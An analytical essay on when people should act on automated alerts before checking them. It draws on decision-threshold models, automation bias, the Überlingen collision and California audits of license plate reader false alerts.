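# How long people should act on an automated alert before checking it

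## Background: what an alert says and what it means to check one

An automated alert is a message from a computer system that a person, object or event may need action. For example, police officers get alerts about stolen cars, nurses get them about patients who may have sepsis, and school staff get them about objects on camera that may be guns. The person who receives an alert can act at once, check it first, or start acting and check along the way. Which option is reasonable, and for how long, depends on how much the person can infer from the alert alone and what would count as checking it.

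Alerts from license plate readers can go wrong in two quite different ways. *Automated License Plate Recognition (ALPR) Use by Law Enforcement* (Roberts and Casanova, 2012), a guide from the International Association of Chiefs of Police, describes how the equipment works. A camera on a patrol car photographs the plates around it, software converts each photograph into letters and digits, and a program compares the result with one or more lists of wanted plates, which police call hot lists. If those characters match a plate on a list, the officer gets an alert, usually within seconds. Hot lists include stolen cars, stolen plates and the cars of people with arrest warrants. At some of the agencies that Roberts and Casanova surveyed in 2009, they also included uninsured cars and cars with unpaid parking tickets.

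Suppose a police officer gets an alert about a car ahead. The officer knows that software read a string of characters from a photograph and that the same string is on a hot list. In Los Angeles, the alert does not immediately show why the plate is listed, according to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), so the officer has to look up the reason on the patrol car's computer. The officer also does not know whether the software read the characters correctly, whether the listed plate is from the same state, or whether the reason for listing it still holds. Roberts and Casanova tell officers to verify all three. They also caution that the driver may not be the registered owner, which matters when the police want the owner and not the car.

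The gaps matter because Los Angeles officers who respond to an alert often make a "high-risk" stop, in which they call for backup, air support and a supervisor, draw their weapons and order people out of the car.

### How often an alert is true

A false alarm is an alert that is not true, and a missed event is a real event that triggers no alert. People usually describe a detector's accuracy with two rates, the share of true cases it flags and the share of other cases it flags by mistake. The officer already has an alert and needs to know how likely it is to be true. This is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true. It depends on the detector's two rates and on the base rate, which is how common true cases are among everything the detector examines.

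Here is an example with invented numbers. A detector flags 99% of true cases and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest, and 1 case in 10,000 is a true one. Out of a million cases, then, 100 are true, and the detector flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are not true, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of those, which comes to about 1,000. So there are roughly 1,099 alerts, of which 99 are true, or about 9%. In general, if $s$ is the share of true cases flagged, $f$ the share of other cases wrongly flagged and $b$ the base rate, then

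$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

If the base rate rises to 1 in 1,000, about half of the same detector's alerts are true, and at 1 in 100, about 91% are. At 1 in 10,000, making the detector catch every true case leaves the figure at about 9%, while cutting its false alarms to a tenth raises it to about 50%. When true cases are rare, the share of alerts that are true depends almost entirely on the false alarm rate, because the detector has so many more chances to produce a false alarm.

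An alert that is true 9% of the time is still useful. Before the alert, the chance that the case was a true one was 1 in 10,000, and afterwards it is about 900 times higher. Checking is valuable because the alert is strong evidence but still probably false, so both ignoring it and acting as though it were true would often be wrong.

Some real systems resemble the example in scale, with an enormous number of reads and a small number of plates of interest. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General reports that the city police's cameras made 210,568,103 plate reads in August and September 2025, while the cameras inside police cars flagged 5,911 different plates. Dividing flags by reads would not give a true rate, because the reads come from all the cameras and the flags from only some, and a camera can photograph the same car many times. A false alarm rate of 0.1% over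 that many reads would produce about 210,000 false alarms in two months. Plate readers should do much better than that, because a misread plate causes an alert only if the wrong string happens to be on a hot list. Detectors that look for guns or sepsis have no such second filter.

### Uncertain inferences and records that have gone stale

The arithmetic above treats every false alert as the detector's mistake. Some are not, so it helps to have names for the different cases.

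A probabilistic flag, such as a face match, a plate reading or a sepsis risk score, is an alert that a system infers from data. Any such flag may be wrong, even when every record involved is correct.

A record-based alert comes from matching a person or thing to a database entry. If the match is correct, the alert is as accurate as the entry.

A stale record is a database entry that was correct when it was made but no longer is. The standard example is a stolen car whose plate stays on the hot list after the police have returned the car to its owner.

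A plate-reader alert combines a probabilistic flag with a record-based alert, because the system infers the plate's characters and then looks them up on a list. Either step can fail even when the other works. In Los Angeles, officers confirmed 161 alerts in those two months as accurate matches but then found that the cars were not stolen, errors that a sharper camera would not have prevented.

A remedy for one failure can therefore be useless against the other. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), recommends that automated systems give operators confidence scores to help them judge how reliable an output is. This is sensible for a probabilistic flag, because an officer would want to know if the software could not clearly distinguish a B from an 8. But a confidence score for the plate reading doesn't show whether the record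 is out of date. The software can read a plate correctly, with a score of 99.9%, and the driver may still be the car's rightful owner.

### What counts as a check

Verifying an alert means checking it against evidence that does not come from the alert. A plate reader's alert can be checked in several ways, some more thorough than others.

The easiest check is to look at the car. The officer compares the real plate with the characters on the screen, along with the state and, if the list gives them, the make and colour. This catches misreadings. Under the Virginia State Police's *Automatic License Plate Recognition System Model Policy* (2025), an alert does not amount to reasonable suspicion, the legal ground an officer needs for a stop. Before stopping anyone, the officer must either find separate grounds or confirm that the plate or vehicle matches the information in the database behind the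 alert. An officer who correctly confirms a match can still stop an innocent driver, because the database entry may be outdated.

The officer can also run the plate through the live database, by computer or over the radio. The hot list in the patrol car is a copy and can be out of date. In the 2009 survey, 43% of the 40 agencies that answered updated their lists once a day, and 38% loaded them from USB drives. Virginia's policy now calls for an update at least every 24 hours, with the state police sending out the national list four times a day. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Field Protocols* require deputies to load fresh data before they use a reader. After an alert, when it is safe to do so, deputies must compare the plate with the image and confirm that the hit is still "active". A live query shows whether someone has removed an entry from the source, but not whether someone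 forgot to remove one.

For that, the officer has to ask the people who made the entry, which American police call hit confirmation. The FBI sets out the rules in the *Introduction* (2026) to its manual for the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the national database of stolen property, wanted people and missing people. Before an arrest or a seizure, the officer's agency must contact the agency that entered the record and ask whether this is the same person or property, and whether the warrant or theft report is still outstanding. In the FBI's view, a hit alone does not amount to probable cause, the standard for an arrest, which is higher than the suspicion needed for a stop.

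Even a confirmed record can support less than it appears to. The FBI gives the example of a car that is still missing two years after it was stolen. A confirmed hit very soon after the theft would likely be enough to arrest the driver. After two years, the record is still true, but the driver may well have bought the car in good faith, so the officer needs additional facts before making an arrest. Checking the record can confirm that the car is stolen, but the officer has to find out some other way whether the driver stole it.

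### Acting on the machine's word

People do not always make these checks. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. The idea comes from the 1990s, when psychologists working with NASA studied how pilots used automated aids in the cockpit. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, gave what became the standard definition.

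In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two kinds of mistake that the bias leads to. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated alert or recommendation, either without verifying it or despite other information against it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine on the advice of a faulty automated checklist. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not report it, as when a pilot fails to notice a drift in altitude because no warning sounded. How long to act on an alert before checking it is mostly a question about commission errors, though an officer busy with a false alert may also miss something else.

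Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) point out in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that the term "automation bias" makes sense only where evidence against the automated output was accessible. A pilot who follows a bad instruction shows automation bias if the other instruments contradict it, but not if nothing does. They distinguish weak automation bias, where people never consult the contrary evidence within reach, from strong automation bias, where people are aware of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. They consider weak bias a kind of negligence and strong bias misplaced deference.

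The same distinction applies to the officer and the hatchback. One officer might never radio in, when a call would have revealed that the owner had the car back. Another might hear this from the dispatcher and still keep the driver in handcuffs. A rule that makes people check sooner would help with the first failure but might do nothing about the second.

### Three lengths of time

The question "How long did they act on the alert?" can therefore mean several things. Suppose the alert on the hatchback comes at 10:00. The officer stops the car at 10:02 and radios the dispatcher about the plate at 10:05. At 10:11 the dispatcher reports that the owner got the car back a week ago, and at 10:30 the officer lets the driver go.

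The time to first check runs from the alert to the first attempt at verification, which here is five minutes. It does not include the six minutes the officer then waits for the dispatcher's answer, a wait the officer may have little control over.

The time to release runs from the first contrary information to the end of the action, so it can be long even when the first check is quick. Here it is nineteen minutes. Contrary information is any fact available to the people acting that makes the alert less likely to be true, whether or not it comes from a check. If the driver had shown the officer a police receipt for the recovered car at 10:03, the time to release would have started then, before anyone had tried to verify the alert, and would have been twenty-seven minutes.

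The life of an alert is how long it can prompt action before it expires or someone withdraws it. The hatchback's plate stayed on the list for a week after the owner had the car back, and that week is the important part of the alert's life. No officer on the street could have shortened it, because an alert's life depends on whoever keeps the list. Practice varies a great deal even within one city. Manual entries by the Los Angeles police expire after three days, as the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General notes, while entries by the county sheriff have no automatic expiry. Entries in the state's database stay until someone locates the car and the agency that made the entry removes it.

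The national database falls somewhere in between. The *Introduction* to the FBI's manual requires agencies to review most kinds of record when they are 60 to 90 days old and again about once a year, and the system retires records that nobody validates. For vehicles and licence plates, a state can ask to do only the first review. So if an agency forgets to clear the record of a car that was recovered within a week, two months or more may pass before the record is due for review.

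The evidence on each length of time comes from different sources. Evidence on the time to first check comes mainly from laboratory experiments and hospital field studies, where researchers can observe whether and when someone looks beyond the alert. For the time to release, some experiments test how people respond to contrary information, but much of the evidence comes from reports on individual cases, which give a detailed timeline of one event but don't show how typical it was. Evidence on the life of the alert comes from audits and operating manuals. An audit can show that a record was out of date but not how long anyone acted on it. In Los Angeles, the software let officers pick only one outcome from a menu and recorded "no action taken" if they picked nothing, so the inspector general could count the cars that were not stolen but could not reliably reconstruct what officers did after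 each alert.

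## Theory: when acting before checking is justified

Someone who acts on an alert before checking it may harm a person who has done nothing wrong. Someone who checks first may let a theft or an illness run on in the meantime. Five quantities are enough to compare the two risks:

- $p$ is the probability that the alert is true. For someone who knows nothing beyond the alert itself, this is the positive predictive value.
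- $a$ is the loss for each minute of delay if the alert is true.
- $F$ is the harm of starting to act on a false alert, even if the action ends a moment later.
- $h$ is the harm for each further minute of acting on a false alert.
- $v$ is the number of minutes a check takes.

Assume for now that the check always gives the right answer, and that the person stops as soon as it shows the alert to be false. The losses are then:

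| | Alert is true | Alert is false |
|---|---|---|
| Check first | $a\,v$ | 0 |
| Act first, check meanwhile | 0 | $F + h\,v$ |

Weighting each loss by its probability, checking first costs $p\,a\,v$ on average and acting first costs $(1-p)(F+h\,v)$. So acting first is better when

$$p\,a\,v > (1-p)(F + h\,v), \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{F+h\,v}{a\,v+F+h\,v}$$

Medicine has had a formula of this form for decades. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) uses $B$ for the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and $H$ for the net harm of treating one who does not. A doctor who can do no more tests should treat when the probability of disease exceeds $1/(1+B/H) = H/(B+H)$. For alerts, $B$ is $a\,v$ and $H$ is $F+h\,v$.

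A slower check generally strengthens the case for acting first. Acting first is justified when the odds $p/(1-p)$ exceed $F/(a\,v) + h/a$. The first term is very large when the length of the check, $v$, is small, so if starting to act does real harm, a check that takes a few seconds should almost always come first. If starting does no harm, $v$ drops out and the threshold for $p$ is $h/(a+h)$.

### A payment and a car

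Suppose a bank's fraud software flags a transfer of $5,000, and 10% of such alerts are true. Each minute of delay adds one percentage point to the chance that a thief moves the money out of reach, so $a$ is $50. Holding an honest customer's payment costs the customer $2 in nuisance at the start and 5 cents a minute after that. Phoning the customer to check takes half an hour. (All of these numbers are invented.)

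If 10% of alerts are true, checking first costs an average of 0.1 × 50 × 30, or $150, per alert. Acting first costs an average of 0.9 × (2 + 1.50), or $3.15. The bank should therefore hold the payment and then phone. The same would apply even if only one alert in 400 were true, because acting first costs less on average whenever more than about 0.23% of alerts are true.

Now take the officer behind the hatchback. Let one unit be the harm from a minute's delay in recovering a stolen car, so $a$ is 1. This harm is small because the officer is already following the car. Suppose that ordering an innocent driver out at gunpoint does 100 units of harm at once, counting the terror and the small chance that someone gets shot, and that each minute in handcuffs does 5 more. The dispatcher takes six minutes to answer. For $p$, take 29%, an upper limit from the audit figures in the next section.

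Checking first has an expected loss of 0.29 × 1 × 6, or 1.74 units. Acting first has an expected loss of 0.71 × (100 + 30), or about 92. The officer should therefore check first, and doubling or halving any one of these numbers would not change that. Acting first would be better only if the officer were more than 95% sure that the alert was real.

A much larger $a$ can justify acting before the dispatcher answers. If the alert concerned an abducted child, and each minute of delay did 60 times as much harm, doing so would be right even at 29%. But it would still be wrong to skip the five-second comparison of the car's plate with the plate on the screen, because the threshold for a check that short stays at about 95%.

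The officer can also follow the car while the dispatcher looks up the record, which does almost no harm to an innocent driver and keeps a thief in view. In the model, following is a separate action with its own, much smaller $F$ and $h$. An alert too weak to justify a gunpoint stop can easily justify following someone for six minutes.

### Acting first is no reason to check late

The medical version of the model has two thresholds for the probability of disease. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer advise doctors to withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without further testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between.

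This also applies to weak alerts, some of which are so unlikely to be true that even checking them is a waste of effort. It applies less well to strong alerts. Pauker and Kassirer were weighing tests that carry risks, and a doctor who is nearly certain of a diagnosis may have no reason to run one. But a bank that has held a payment can still phone the customer, and an officer who has stopped a car can still ask the dispatcher to look up the record. A strong alert may justify acting before checking, but it doesn't necessarily justify delaying the check.

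Suppose the action has begun and the person puts off the check by $d$ minutes. If the alert is true, nothing is gained by waiting. If it is false, someone suffers for $d$ minutes longer. Putting off the check therefore has an expected cost of

$$(1-p)\,h\,d$$

and it makes sense only if checking now would cost more than checking later by at least that amount. If the bank leaves its phone call for the morning shift, twelve hours later, the expected cost is 0.9 × 0.05 × 720, or $32.40. If calling at night costs an extra $4 in wages, the bank should call at night. If a check at night meant sending out an investigator for an extra $200, it should wait.

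Each minute the officer delays calling the dispatcher does 0.71 × 5, or about 3.6, units of harm, more than three times as much as a minute's delay in recovering a stolen car would. An officer alone with a driver may have a good reason not to use the radio, since the distraction could be dangerous, but that reason no longer applies once a second officer arrives. So even where acting first is right, the time to first check should usually be close to zero.

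This is an instance of a general result about the value of information, meaning how much better off a person can expect to be by learning something before choosing. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the best-known version, which the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Let $A_j$ be the acts open to someone and $E_k$ the possible results of an observation. Write $U(A_j \mid E_k)$ for the expected utility of an act given a result. Then

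$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j U(A_j \mid E_k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,U(A_j \mid E_k)$$

On the left, the person sees the result before choosing the best act, while on the right they choose one act for every result. The left side can't be smaller, because a person who has seen the result can still choose what they would have chosen without it. So free evidence never lowers expected utility. Checking an alert before acting is not free, because it loses $a\,v$ if the alert is true. Once the action is under way, checking no longer causes that loss and often takes only the effort of a phone call.

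Good also addressed evidence that a person already has but hasn't consulted. Torsell recounts that Good treated looking it up as one more observation, worth making whenever it takes negligible time and effort. A police department has such evidence when its own files contain a note that a car was recovered.

An observation is worth nothing when the same act is best whatever the result. The US National Academies illustrate this with a patient whose probability of disease would be 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one. Many physicians would skip the test because neither result would change what they did. In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem may be false. They would replace "look before you leap" with the advice to make your act depend on the answer to a question. For alerts, the two rules usually lead to the same action, but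 theirs excludes a common kind of pointless check, in which an officer radios the dispatcher but would keep the driver in handcuffs whatever the answer.

One condition of the theorem, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes, is that the person's acts must not change the probabilities of the states they are uncertain about. When acts do change them, more information can leave the person worse off. For example, if a thief has taken over a customer's phone, a call from the bank warns the thief, so the bank should check some other way.

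### When to stop

Once the action has started, the harm $F$ has already happened, and stopping will not undo it. What remains is a choice about the next minute. If the alert is true, stopping costs $a$, and if it is false, continuing costs $h$. Continuing is worthwhile only while $p\,a > (1-p)\,h$, so the person should stop when

$$p < \frac{h}{a+h}$$

With the hatchback numbers, the threshold for continuing the stop is 83%, lower than the threshold of about 96% for starting it. An officer who was 90% sure should not have drawn a gun, but once it is drawn, the officer has reason to hold the driver until the dispatcher answers. An officer who is 29% sure should neither start the stop nor continue it.

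Contrary information changes $p$. How much it does so depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often one would see that information if the alert were true, divided by how often one would see it if the alert were false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(\text{information} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{information} \mid \text{false})}$$

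Suppose the hot list describes a grey saloon and the officer is looking at a red hatchback. Assume that a mismatch like this occurs in 2% of true alerts, because of clerical errors, and in 95% of false ones. If at most 29% of alerts are true, the odds that an alert is true before the officer looks at the car are at most 0.29/0.71, or 0.41. Multiplying by 0.02/0.95 gives odds of at most 0.0086 after the officer sees the mismatch, a probability of less than 1%. Continuing would be justified only if a minute's delay on a true alert were more than 116 times as bad as a minute of wrongful detention.

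The same observation matters less when alerts are more reliable. If 95% of alerts were true, an alert would still have about a 29% chance of being true after the officer saw the wrong make, and if 99.9% were true, the chance would be about 95%. So the officer needs some idea of how reliable the alert was before deciding whether a discrepancy should end the action.

Information that contradicts an alert is often uncertain. An officer who glimpses a car's badge in the dark may think it is the wrong make in 10% of true alerts and 60% of false ones. That impression lowers the probability that the alert is true from 29% to about 6%, not to 1%. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the value-of-evidence theorem to such evidence, representing it as a set of likelihood ratios. A poor look at the car is still worth having, as long as the officer takes into account how unreliable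 it is.

The assumed 95% fits misread plates, where the camera reads one car's plate as another's. Stale records need a separate model because the make, colour and state will all match.

Some evidence comes from the action itself. Innocent drivers who are ordered out at gunpoint may panic and shake, argue or run, and an officer may take this as a sign of guilt. If they react this way about as often as thieves do, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the officer learns almost nothing from the reaction.

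The stopping rule's one real weakness is that it treats stopping as reversible, when releasing a driver may be final. If letting a thief go would cause a total loss of $L$, and the dispatcher will answer in $w$ minutes, continuing to hold the driver is justified when $p\,L > (1-p)\,h\,w$. This can allow a somewhat longer hold than the simple rule does. But if the car is the wrong make and the wait is six minutes, $L$ would have to be about 3,500 times the loss from a minute's delay in recovering a stolen car. The argument also supports waiting only for a particular answer that will arrive at a known time, not holding someone in case something turns up.

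### Warnings that leave no time to check

Airliner crews should act on some alerts at once. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system, known as TCAS or ACAS, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and gives two kinds of alert. According to *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022), a traffic advisory comes 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and a resolution advisory comes 15 to 35 seconds before. On a traffic advisory, the crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A resolution advisory is an instruction to climb or descend, and the crew should reach the required vertical speed within five seconds.

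*SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, published by the UK Civil Aviation Authority, requires pilots to follow an advisory from the aircraft's collision avoidance system immediately, even against an air traffic controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

The model gives the same answer. If a check takes longer than the time left, pilots who check a true alert first will lose the aircraft, whereas acting on a false alert means only a brief climb or descent. Even if a collision were only 100,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, pilots should follow any advisory with more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being true. Pilots who follow this rule will act on some false alarms. *Overview of ACAS II* (2014), from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, acknowledges that the system sometimes gives unnecessary alerts.

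This arrangement still includes checking. The traffic advisory gives the crew some seconds to look before they have to act. During the manoeuvre, the system keeps recalculating and can strengthen or reverse the resolution advisory.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with a crew of two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was using two workstations to handle both planes and a late arrival at another airport. Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the planes collided in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

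At 21:34:42, both crews got a traffic advisory. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend, in a message that took almost eight seconds to transmit. At 21:34:56, as the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down, its system gave the advisory "climb, climb" and the Boeing's gave "descend, descend". The Boeing descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. At 21:35:24, the Tupolev's system issued an advisory to climb faster. Eight seconds later, the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

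The Tupolev crew had 36 seconds to choose between two conflicting instructions. This section recommends giving weight to contrary information from a person, but the controller's instruction was poor evidence against the advisory. He had given it before the advisory existed, and his radar could not show the Boeing's descent until the screen refreshed at 21:35:24. He also told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left. The BFU observes that a resolution advisory comes only when other safeguards, such as separation by a controller, have failed or are not enough. Crews should therefore expect controllers to be mistaken or working from outdated information in many of the cases where the advisory is right, which means the likelihood ratio of a conflicting instruction is not far from 1.

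Delay or refusal also endangers people in the other aircraft. The two systems coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends. According to the CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)*, a crew that doesn't respond limits what the other aircraft's system can do and makes that system less effective than it would be if the first aircraft had none.

The BFU attributed the accident partly to the crew, but it also cited the controller's failure to notice the conflict in time, the staffing in Zurich, and rules that were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's flight manual described controllers' instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional one, whereas the FAA notes that the Boeing's operator used guidance that was clear about following the advisory. An act-at-once rule depends on everyone having the same rule, but in 2002 each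 crew followed its own procedures, which differed.

Pilots still often fail to follow advisories. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski used radar data covering nine million flight hours and classified only 38% of resolution advisories as followed. In another 58%, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. Results improved markedly by 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol conceded the study could not directly determine whether these responses make flying less safe.

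*TCAS RA Not Followed* reports a Eurocontrol and IATA survey of 3,800 pilots, in which only 15% of advisories were not followed. The radar study's figure was probably higher partly because it counted climbing too slowly as not following the advisory. In 45% of the cases where surveyed pilots didn't follow the advisory, the main reason was that they had the other aircraft in sight, which is a form of checking. But *From our Operations Manual Part A (EU-OPS)*, an airline manual that a pilot copied to an online forum, warns that the aircraft a pilot can see may not be the one that set off the alert.

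That manual also ranks ground-proximity warnings, which alert a crew that the aircraft is about to hit terrain, above collision advisories. The reasoning is similar, since the crew has little time and pulling up needlessly does little harm. When two such alerts conflict, the crew follows the preset ranking instead of judging them on the spot.

Few alerts on the ground are like cockpit warnings. A stop at gunpoint can do serious harm, the officer can usually wait six minutes, and the dispatcher can find out things the plate reader cannot detect. Anyone who wants to act on an alert before checking it should be able to show that a check would take longer than the time available and that acting would do little harm if the alert is false.

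### Objections to the model

An obvious objection is that nobody who receives an alert knows $p$, $a$ or $h$. Medicine still has this problem after decades of work on thresholds. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how to determine the treatment threshold, which varies with how ill the patient is and how much weight doctors and patients give to different outcomes. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that no one can know in advance how a treatment will affect an individual patient, so doctors have to rely on data from groups.

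Rough numbers are often enough, though. The bank should hold the payment whether $p$ is 1% or 60%, and the officer should check before acting at either 5% or 90%. An organisation can estimate $p$ more precisely by recording how its alerts turn out, and $v$ by timing its checks. It can turn these estimates into a rule in advance, so that no one has to calculate anything when an alert arrives. The values of $a$ and $h$ will still depend partly on judgement, but the organisation will at least have to state them.

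This reply does not work when the plausible range for $p$ lies on both sides of the threshold. Good's theorem also does not carry over to people whose probabilities are imprecise, as *Can free evidence be bad?* shows for the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide. Someone who can say only that $p$ is between 10% and 90% therefore cannot rely on the theorem alone to justify checking at once. In practice, they can usually take a milder action while they find out more, as when the officer follows the car.

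A deeper objection is that the model adds up harms to different people. The car's owner bears $a$, while the driver who did nothing wrong bears $F$ and $h$ without being asked how they compare with $a$. In medicine, it is usually the same patient who could benefit from treatment or be harmed by it, and that patient can say how the two compare. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this by multiplying the harm of treatment by a weight that reflects the patient's values.

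It can still help to give extra weight to harm to an innocent person. If that harm counts $k$ times as much as an equal loss to the owner, the stopping threshold becomes $k\,h/(a+k\,h)$. When $a$ and $h$ are equal, the threshold is 50% with no extra weight and 91% with a weight of 10. Some people will reject any such weighting because they think no saving to car owners can justify pointing a gun at someone who is probably innocent. They can set a minimum $p$ for that action regardless of the other numbers, much as legal standards of suspicion do, and use the model only above it.

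The objection is weaker in the cockpit, where a needless climb would jolt the same people a necessary one would save. It is strongest for stale records, because they can cause repeated false alerts about the same person. The owner may be stopped again each time a plate reader photographs the hatchback, so an estimate of $F$ based on a single stop will be too low.

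## Official audits: misread alerts compared with out-of-date records

Two California audits measured how often plate-reader alerts are wrong. In Roseville, a city near Sacramento, the police counted alerts in which a camera had misread the plate. In Los Angeles, the Police Commission's inspector general counted alerts in which the camera had read the plate correctly but the car was not stolen. Neither published a figure for the other error, so the two results cannot be compared directly.

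### Roseville

The Roseville Police Department examined 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to felonies. The camera had misread the plate in 1,011 (71%), and in the other 416 (29%) the plate really was on the list. According to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026), which relays a Business Insider investigation, the alerts date from 2023 and 2024. That is about two a day.

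Few misreads match a plate on the hot list, but cars on the list are also rare, so misreads can cause most alerts even when the cameras read most plates correctly. The 71% is therefore not the share of all plates that the cameras misread. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 million cars pass the cameras, 100 of them are on the list, the cameras misread 5% of plates, and one misread in 2,000 matches a listed plate. The cameras then read 95 of the listed cars correctly and misread 500,000 plates in all, which causes 250 false alerts. About 72% of alerts are misreads. Halving the number of misreads would still leave 56% of alerts wrong.

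This also shows the problem with some of the larger figures in the press. Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras Are Going To Get Drivers Killed* takes 20 billion plate scans a month, assumes 99% accuracy and calculates 200 million errors. Those errors would be misreads, most of which would never trigger an alert.

Flock Safety, which supplies Roseville's cameras, replied that the city is not typical. Roseville photographs only the backs of cars, to avoid recording drivers' faces. According to Carscoops, Flock also said that the cameras were older models and stood higher and farther from the traffic than it usually recommends. Flock says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in the best conditions.

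A camera's accuracy looks higher when measured per character than per plate. A standard California plate has seven characters. If a camera got each one right 96% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole plate right only about 75% of the time, since $0.96^7 \approx 0.75$. In practice errors cluster on blurry photographs, so fewer than about 25% of plates would contain an error. The 96% figure is not enough to work out how many alerts are wrong, because that also depends on the list and on how many wanted cars drive past.

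Flock says the cameras have improved a lot since 2024. Roseville has not confirmed this, and its data for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. Davis Vanguard reports that in April 2025 a police supervisor told Flock that 16 of the 17 plates flagged in the previous week were wrong. One week is a small sample, and a supervisor is more likely to write to Flock after a bad week. The cameras also missed cars that officers were looking for, including some connected with mailbox burglaries and a break-in at a deli. Making the software more cautious to reduce misreads could cause it to miss more cars.

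The hatchback example in the previous section used 29% as an upper limit on the chance that an alert is true, because the 416 correct matches may include cars that nobody was looking for any more. Roseville does not say how many such cars there were. Finding out probably meant asking other police forces. The department described 101 incidents from one year in which the cameras had led to police action, and CBS News reported that 98% of the cars had been stolen outside the city, so another agency would normally have made the entry.

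Roseville says none of the 1,011 misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher first compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that made the entry whether it still wants the car, while officers look for the car. When they find it, they must read the plate themselves and repeat it to the dispatcher. They may stop the car only once the department has confirmed that it is still linked to an active crime.

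The count of zero wrongful stops is the department's own, and Davis Vanguard reports that the department was "not aware of" any, which is a weaker claim. But the procedure makes a low number believable. It also adds little delay, because most of the checking takes place while officers are searching for the car. Roseville's cameras are fixed to the roadside, so the car has driven on by the time the dispatcher sees an alert, and officers have to find it anyway.

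### Los Angeles

The alerts in the Los Angeles audit came from cameras inside police cars, so the flagged car was often right in front of the officer. According to the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General, officers received about 50,000 alerts on 5,911 different plates in August and September 2025, an average of more than eight per plate. Many were duplicates, because when several police cars arrive at one scene, their cameras all photograph the same car.

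Officers recovered 337 stolen cars. In another 161 alerts, they confirmed the plate matched but found that the car was not stolen. They also recovered 24 stolen plates from cars that nobody had reported stolen. Thieves take plates from ordinary cars to disguise stolen ones, so an alert can be right about the plate without showing whose car it is.

Press reports describe the figure of 161 in different ways. 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People* says the police pulled over 161 innocent people in two months. CBS News' *LAPD pauses use of Flock license plate reading cameras* reports 161 traffic stops, and Sims's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* also says the police pulled over 161 people.

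The inspector general counted alerts, not stops, and wrote that "subsequent investigations determined the vehicles were not stolen". An investigation could have been a stop at gunpoint, or an officer reading the record on the patrol car's computer and driving on. The software's "not stolen" option did not record whether anyone had stopped the car. The inspector general's staff reviewed body-camera video and incident reports for stops that ended in an arrest, but they describe no such review for the 161 alerts.

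Some of the 161 were probably stops, since the inspector general discusses the inconvenience to owners and the department's legal liability. The 161 may also leave out stops for which the officer recorded no outcome. The inspector general warns that the data are not a "complete or accurate measure" of what officers did. The 4,575 alerts with no action recorded, the 1,182 with an inaccurate or inconsistent action, the 161 and the 337 add up to 6,255, but there were only 5,911 plates, so some cars must be counted more than once.

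The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, searched news reports and court records across the United States and found at least 27 wrongful stops linked to plate readers since 2018. If all 161 Los Angeles alerts led to stops, one city had about six times as many in two months. This is possible, because most wrongful stops never reach a newspaper or a court, but the difference is a reason not to assume that every alert led to a stop.

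Straight Arrow News' *LAPD cancels Flock contract after cameras falsely flagged vehicles as stolen* calculated a "32.3% error rate" for Flock by dividing 161 by 161 plus 337. But the alerts came from cameras made by another company, Axon, and those cameras had read the plates correctly. The police department's chief information officer said in the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD suspends use of Flock surveillance cameras over privacy issues* (2026) that the department wanted clear terms on who owns the data, which suggests that false alerts did not cause the break with Flock.

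The 32.3% also leaves out every plate on which officers took no action. Dividing the number of out-of-date plates by all 5,911 plates gives 2.7%, but this figure is no better, because it assumes that all the other plates belonged on the list. The chance that an entry is still good after an officer in Los Angeles has confirmed the plate matches might therefore be 68% or 97%, or it might be below 68% if the plates that officers ignored were out of date more often than the rest.

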